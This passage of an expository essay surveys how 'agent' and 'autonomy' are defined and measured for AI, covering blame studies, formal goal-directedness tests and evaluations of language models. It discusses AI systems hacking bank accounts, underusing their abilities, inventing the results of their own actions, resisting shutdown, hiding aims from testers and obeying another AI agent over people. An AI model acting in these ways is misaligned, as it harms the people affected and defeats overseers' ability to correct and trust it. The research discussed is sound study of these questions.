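LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, would call the sorter an agent, because its 2024 definition, quoted by Bent, is a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which step runs next. Anthropic's definition from the same year requires models to "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", so the sorter probably fails, because the scripts fix everything after the first choice. Nvidia's definition, which Benthall and Clark quote, requires a system to perceive, reason, act and learn from feedback, and the sorter doesn't learn. Google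 describes agents as pursuing goals for users with reasoning, planning and memory, but the sorter has no memory and hardly plans.

None of the four companies' definitions requires an agent to set its own goals. But someone who reads that a shop "uses AI agents" can't tell whether a model chooses between three scripts or runs the whole refund department.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by treating agency as a matter of degree. Three of the best-known accounts overlap a lot:

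- Alan Chan and colleagues (2023) look at four things, as Benthall and Clark summarise them: whether a system can reach a goal without being told how, how far it aims at goals, how little people stand between it and its effects, and how far ahead it plans.
- Yonadav Shavit and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, ask how complex the goals and the surroundings are, how well the system adapts, and how far it can work with "limited direct supervision".
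- Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) consider autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (how many fields it works in).

On these accounts the email sorter is slightly agentic, and nobody has to decide whether it is really an agent. A regulator could also require more checks on systems with large effects, even if those systems plan badly. But the grades don't remove the ambiguity in "autonomous", because "limited supervision" can mean either that a system needs little supervision or that it gets little. The dangerous case is a system that gets little supervision despite needing a lot.

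### Bent's minimum

Bent wants a minimum as well as grades. To count as an agent, a system must:

1. Change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure.
2. Pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt those goals to circumstances.
3. Keep track of the state of its environment between interactions.

Systems that pass are then graded on five scales, including autonomy, which means working without constant guidance and recovering from errors. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, but a simple chatbot fails all three requirements because it only turns messages into replies, has no lasting plan and forgets everything afterwards.

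That verdict is reasonable for a simple chatbot, but many chatbots do more. Suppose one helps Leila apply for a visa over several weeks. It keeps notes on which documents she has, works out what she should do next and changes the plan when her passport expires. It seems to meet the second and third requirements. Whether it meets the first depends on whether Leila counts as part of its environment. If she does, the chatbot has a lasting effect each time she follows its advice; otherwise, it has only produced text.

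Bent rules out basic chatbots on this point, but says a recommendation system may qualify because it affects what users do. By that standard, Leila's chatbot should qualify too. Bent is similarly inconsistent about old expert systems, excluding them partly because they don't learn, although learning is one of the five scales and not part of the minimum.

Ferreira proposes a different minimum for an agent, with five elements: perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. A system that lacks any one of them isn't an agent, however capable it is. Constraint means limits on what the system may do, so on a strict reading a program with no limits wouldn't be an agent, even though regulators would probably most want to know about that kind of program.

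Either minimum would help researchers compare results, since they would at least be testing the same kind of thing. But Bent also hopes to help policymakers, and Leila's chatbot could give her disastrous advice whether or not it meets the minimum.

### Who hacked the bank?

These definitions could affect who gets the blame when something goes wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies to test this, recruiting 689 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts after talking to a user. They rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without the AI and without the user.

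In the first study, 50 people read that Henry had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly". They rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and Henry at 42. The second study varied who decided what. The effect sizes in brackets are the average gap between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

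| Who decided | Cause | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Henry chose the goal and the means | AI 62, Henry 82 (0.52) | AI 47, Henry 87 (0.96) |
| Henry chose the goal, the AI chose the means | AI 80, Henry 51 (0.69) | AI 74, Henry 50 (0.48) |
| The AI chose both | AI 78, Henry 48 (0.58) | AI 73, Henry 49 (0.44) |

Once the AI chose the means, its blame rose by 27 points and Henry's fell by 37. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to any rating, although philosophers might think this the bigger step. (The study recruited 159 people, but the reported group sizes add up to 162, so there is a small error somewhere.)

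The experiment can't separate agency from autonomy. Carro and Lagnado use the two terms "almost interchangeably", because the only part of agency they varied was how far the AI directed itself. The stories also differed in other ways. Only the first calls Henry "a malicious user", which must account for some of the fall in his blame. The second and third describe the AI as acting "autonomously", a word the first doesn't use, so some of the effect could come from the word itself. A version of the second story without it would have been a useful check.

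A later study shows how much description can matter. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. With this description, Henry's rating for causing the losses when he had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, though he had done the same thing. Participants rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69.

### Is the ambiguity strategic?

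LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry benefits from words like "agent" having several meanings. The public understands an agent as something that deliberates, has intentions and may be morally responsible, while an engineer can use the word for a loop that calls a language model, runs a tool and repeats. A company can advertise in language that suggests the public meaning, then fall back on the engineering one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

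This resembles Turner's charge of word games, but he was criticising arguments for AI risk, while they mostly criticise hype. They use "strategic" to mean that the effects on the audience are foreseeable and that institutions reward those effects, even if every speaker is sincere.

The plainer explanation is that each field inherited its own usage. Benthall and Clark list separate definitions from classic AI, law, recent research and industry, and Wooldridge and Jennings warned about the word "agent" in 1995, long before anyone sold language models. LaCroix and colleagues concede in a footnote that the word has a legitimate technical history. They object to what happens when people other than engineers use it.

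The two explanations are compatible. Inheritance explains why the meanings exist, and incentives may explain why companies choose the most impressive one for their advertising. But the stronger charge, of retreating to a modest definition when challenged, needs its own evidence. For "agent", LaCroix and colleagues quote Google's description and some excited headlines, but cite no case of Google retreating in this way. Their evidence for "reasoning" is better. A well-known paper on getting language models to write out their steps left open whether the models were "actually" reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in its title.

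Their own account also depends on an unstated sense of "autonomy". They write that the appearance of initiative in these systems comes "not from autonomy, but from repeated model calls". That may be right if autonomy means forming one's own intentions. But if it means running without help, repeated calls are how the system achieves it, and METR's tests measure how much of it the system has. So an engineer could call the system autonomous and a philosopher could deny it, even if they agreed on everything the software does.

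LaCroix and colleagues also worry that calling systems agents instead of tools makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The bank experiments support this for users, whose blame fell sharply once the AI chose the means, but not for developers. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer's causal role and blame about the same whether the user or the AI chose to hack the bank. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developer's mistake differed between the two versions, but it gives companies little reason to expect a jury to excuse them because their system is called an agent.

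## Can agency be defined precisely enough to measure?

Companies, testers and lawmakers mostly define "agent" and "autonomous" in words, and two careful people can disagree about whether the same chatbot fits the same definition. Since 2018 several groups of researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have tried to write more precise definitions using formulas. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to ask how best to predict a thing's behaviour.

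### A stone, a thermostat and a go program

We take what Dennett called the physical stance when we predict a thing's behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. We take the *intentional stance* when we predict its behavior by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). On this view, a thing has goals to the extent that treating it as having them predicts its behavior well.

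A falling stone does badly on this test, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without looking ahead, does well. A physical description of it is mostly a vast list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "it heats when the room is cold" and "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

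Wooldridge and Jennings had used a similar criterion in 1995, and Fernandez proposed one during the coherence debate. All of these criteria leave out how to compare the two descriptions, and the formulas are meant to supply that method.

### Balloons in a grid

One of the three researchers behind the 2018 formula was Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about oracles ten years earlier. The formula compares two families of explanation. A "device" reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an "agent" mostly takes the best available step towards some goal. If we start out undecided between them, then

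P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion sets of rules, and an agent as something heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, G was about 1 in 82,000 and D about 1 in 77 million, so the probability that it was an agent came to 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent,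 so the formula allows for inefficient routes.

The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. The researchers noted that the triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid walls, but their list of possible goals included only the four balloons.

The result also depends on how we penalise complicated explanations. If we ignore computing time, a device description can include a planning program for a fixed extra penalty, and the difference between agents and devices largely disappears. If we penalise computing time but exempt the planning in agent descriptions, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate, which is reasonable, but someone has to choose the size of the extra penalty.

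### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objected that a formula which looks only at what a system does may wrongly classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so is very good at stopping water. The paper proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

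Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, heading right succeeds 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time.

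In symbols, and slightly simplified, the test is whether

P(π | do(m)) ≠ P(π | do(m′))

where π is the system's policy, m and m′ are two ways the world could respond to its actions, and "do" means that experimenters set the world up that way and the system has a chance to find out. The difference must also disappear when the system's actions no longer affect anything. This second condition excludes things that change along with the world but not because of what their own actions would achieve.

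The test can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues used the method to correct a safety argument. Some researchers had suggested that a content recommender would have no incentive to shift people's opinions if it aimed for the clicks that a model of the user predicted rather than for real clicks. But developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. On that reading, the system does adapt to how it influences people, so the original argument fails.

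*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that it is much looser than the standard of agency people usually apply to humans.

### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead of a yes or no. They ask how much better we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

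score = sum over decisions of the average of [log q(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and q(action) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the action the system took. To allow for imperfect skill, for each level of success the researchers take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then use whichever level fits the system best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also assigns 80% probability to the cheese side, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

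A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they kept the simpler version.

They also proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. They avoid Shah's construction, in which every system maximises some score over its own history, by letting the tester count only goals about chosen features of the world. Without that limit, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it already takes.

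### Four systems, three tests

The three papers discuss much simpler machines, so the verdicts below on the two chatbots are extrapolated from the papers' formulas. Both are versions of Tom's chatbot from the language-model debate. One names a cheap flight to Lisbon once, and the other runs in a loop that tries to book the flight and gives it the result.

| System | Orseau: does a goal explain it better than fixed reactions? | Kenton: would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | MacDermott: does a goal predict its actions? |
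|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Too close to call | No, unless we include its designers | Yes, perfectly |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes if it plans from rules that people can change, no if it is a fixed network | Yes |
| Chatbot answering once | Hard to tell from one answer | Perhaps, if the prompt describes the change | Depends on which goal the tester tries |
| Chatbot in a loop | Usually yes | Probably, since it sees what its actions did | Usually yes, with more decisions to go on |

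The tests disagree most about the thermostat. If an engineer connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep running the air conditioner as the room gets colder. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this rewiring to show that the thermostat pursues its set temperature only while everything around it stays the same. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as one, because the designers would have built it differently for an air conditioner. The rewired thermostat still gets the maximum score on MacDermott's measure, because it now reliably does the worst thing for the room, which counts as much as reliably doing the best.

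That score measures how much evidence we have that a goal is at work. Evidence accumulates with every decision, so a simple system can outscore a better planner. If the chess program has 30 legal moves and one best move each turn, each correct choice adds log 30, or about 3.4, and a perfect game of 40 moves scores 136. A thermostat that switches correctly 200 times scores 139. Working out the best chess moves exactly is far beyond any computer, so in practice a tester would have to approximate.

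Kenton's answer for a chess program that is a fixed network again depends on whether we include the training process. Training under different rules would have produced a different network, but the finished network would play the same way even if the rules changed. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They consider it an insight rather than a defect that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

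A chatbot is harder to classify, because people can tell it what has changed. Suppose the airline swaps two booking codes, so that the code for the 7 a.m. flight now books the one at 10. If the prompt mentions the swap, even the chatbot that answers once will probably give the other code, though its network hasn't changed. But it might give the other code even if the prompt added that nobody would use the answer. It would then fail the second condition, because it is responding to the text, not to what its answer would do. The chatbot in the loop doesn't need to be told about the swap, because it gets a confirmation for the wrong flight and tries again.

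The tests roughly agree that the loop makes the chatbot more of an agent and that we can learn little from a single answer. They disagree about the thermostat because they apply different criteria. Chalmers would presumably settle this by splitting "agent" into agent₁, agent₂ and agent₃.

### Models that measured once

Everyone knows that a person can be able to do a job well and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this. The group, which included Shah from the coherence debate, defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a *given* goal:

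goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Picking at random gives 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's ability would give 18, and the model actually reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

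The difficulty is finding out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The researchers split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block, which was between 5 and 10 centimetres. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In another test, the model had to measure the blocks and then build with them. The researchers used its errors in the first test to simulate how well it could have done in the second. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with a 20% chance that a move went wrong and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage interrupted the work.

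They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

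The models also failed to use their full abilities in other cases. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just one puzzle.

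These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers often train models to be brief, and a model that takes only one measurement may be pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tested only the goal in the prompt, not any goal the model had acquired in training.

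### A key that opens nothing

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. A man who walks away from the bakery may not want bread, or he may think the bakery is the other way. To tell these explanations apart, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

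In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had to walk to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with layouts from no inner walls to a full maze. The model could see the whole grid. It made the best possible move every time on open grids but only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, which changes the picture but not the difficulty, made no significant difference.

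Then the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17% of its walks, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

To find out what the model "believed", they trained a probe, a small second network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got around 70% of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was imprecise about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the mistakes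 came from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%, averaged over the grid sizes), which is odd if the model was acting on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they forced a blurry map to give one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a move to count as right. They also could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, which worked only when they altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text. So the probe shows what information the model contains, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

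The model's written reasoning also changed the probes' accuracy, which fell from 75% to 60% for the map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. An observer who probed the model only after the reasoning might conclude that it represented very little about where it was going.

### Agency relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can be absolute, because it requires four prior choices. Using a thermostat, they run roughly as follows:

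1. **The boundary.** We can count the heater as part of the thermostat or as part of its surroundings.
2. **The source of action.** Whether the thermostat or the person who set the dial starts the heating depends on which causes we include in our model.
3. **The goal.** Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some rule for which goals are meaningful.
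4. **Adaptation.** A thermostat responds to the temperature, but it always responds in the same way, so we can call it adaptive or fixed.

They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They admit that they haven't defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

Formal definitions of agency depend on choices the modeller makes. Kenton and colleagues conceded that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Whether their example thermostat counts as an agent, for instance, changes when the model includes its designers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's method also needs someone to label certain variables as describing how the world works. In the mouse example, the method identifies an agent only when those labels are supplied.

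Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections concern the list of candidate goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, or it might be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese. A tester has to specify one of these goals before applying the formula. They also add a second mouse, which sees the first walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable.

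Some of the objections have decent replies. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a grid with no cheese, wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. But MacDermott's formula gives every mouse in that grid a score of 0, which seems right, since its behaviour there is no evidence of whether it seeks cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that Everitt's method could help with cases where the mouse lacks the ability to reach its goal.

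The list of goals is a harder problem. In one version of their method, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. This helps a tester who suspects that a recommender is steering its users but doesn't know where. The search may not find the goal the designers intended, though. In one experiment, a system could earn its reward anywhere in one region of a grid, and the researchers widened that region in steps. At the widest setting, the real goal scored 18.9 but the search found one that scored about 35, because the system always went to the nearest squares and a narrower goal described this better. A search limited to goals about the grid will also miss a goal about anything else.

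More searching can't remove a deeper limit. As Levine explains, behaviour alone doesn't determine both what a system wants and what it believes, because many pairs of goal and belief produce the same actions. If we know the goal, enough experiments can reveal the beliefs, and the work on internal activity is partly an attempt to identify the beliefs separately. In September 2026 Levine was still inviting mathematicians to help define "goal" and "belief".

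Frame-dependence alone seems less damaging than it sounds. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible rule for choosing frames of agency. For safety questions, the specific concern often determines the frame. Someone who fears that a booking system will resist being switched off should draw the boundary around the network and its scaffold, include the switch among the variables, and test whether the system's behaviour changes when the switch does. Someone else could pick other variables and get a lower score, but they would be answering a different question. The danger is that a company picks those other variables and then presents the low score as evidence that the system won't resist being switched off.

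### Old senses and new scores

Orseau's probability comes closest to Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion of agency, and like that notion it depends on the observer. Kenton's test is nearer to the philosophers' idea of acting for a reason, though it doesn't require mental states. It also identifies the kind of system Omohundro's argument is about, one that chooses actions for their effects. MacDermott's score turns the economist's sense into a matter of degree, and it measures goal-directedness in behaviour, not inner structure. Everitt's score measures diligence, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense could get the highest score by using its full ability to display a good plan. None of the four measures autonomy in the sense of permission to act without approval.

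Soares's "wanting" in the behaviourist sense falls between Kenton's test and MacDermott's score. It requires success across many situations, while MacDermott's score covers only those the system has encountered. So two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the grid.

Christiano objected to Soares that danger comes from wants that people can't redirect. None of the four measures captures such wants as it stands, but a remark by MacDermott and colleagues suggests how one might. They say that if a system takes instructions, the tester should include the instruction in the goal. Suppose Priya's event-planning system gets many requests, half for a hall and half for a picnic in a park, and has to choose a hall or a park each time.

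| System | Score for "do what the prompt asks" | Score for "book a hall, whatever the prompt asks" |
|---|---|---|
| Does what each prompt asks | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always books a hall | 0 | 0.69 |

Both systems get the highest goal-directedness score the formula allows, but only the second has a goal that Priya can't redirect. A tester could run the same comparison on a real model, using many prompts and many suspected goals. The useless key is a weak example of what the tester might find, since no instruction explains the detours.

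The comparison would miss an aim that nobody thought to test for, or one that a system hid until the tests were over. Obedience would also count as reassuring no matter who gave the orders. Levine notes that in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from any person. Those agents might have scored very well for obeying.

A high score in the right-hand column would not always be bad, either. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests however people phrase them, and a model that never helps anyone build a bomb has a goal that its users can't redirect. The formula can detect that kind of resistance, but people still have to judge whether they want it.
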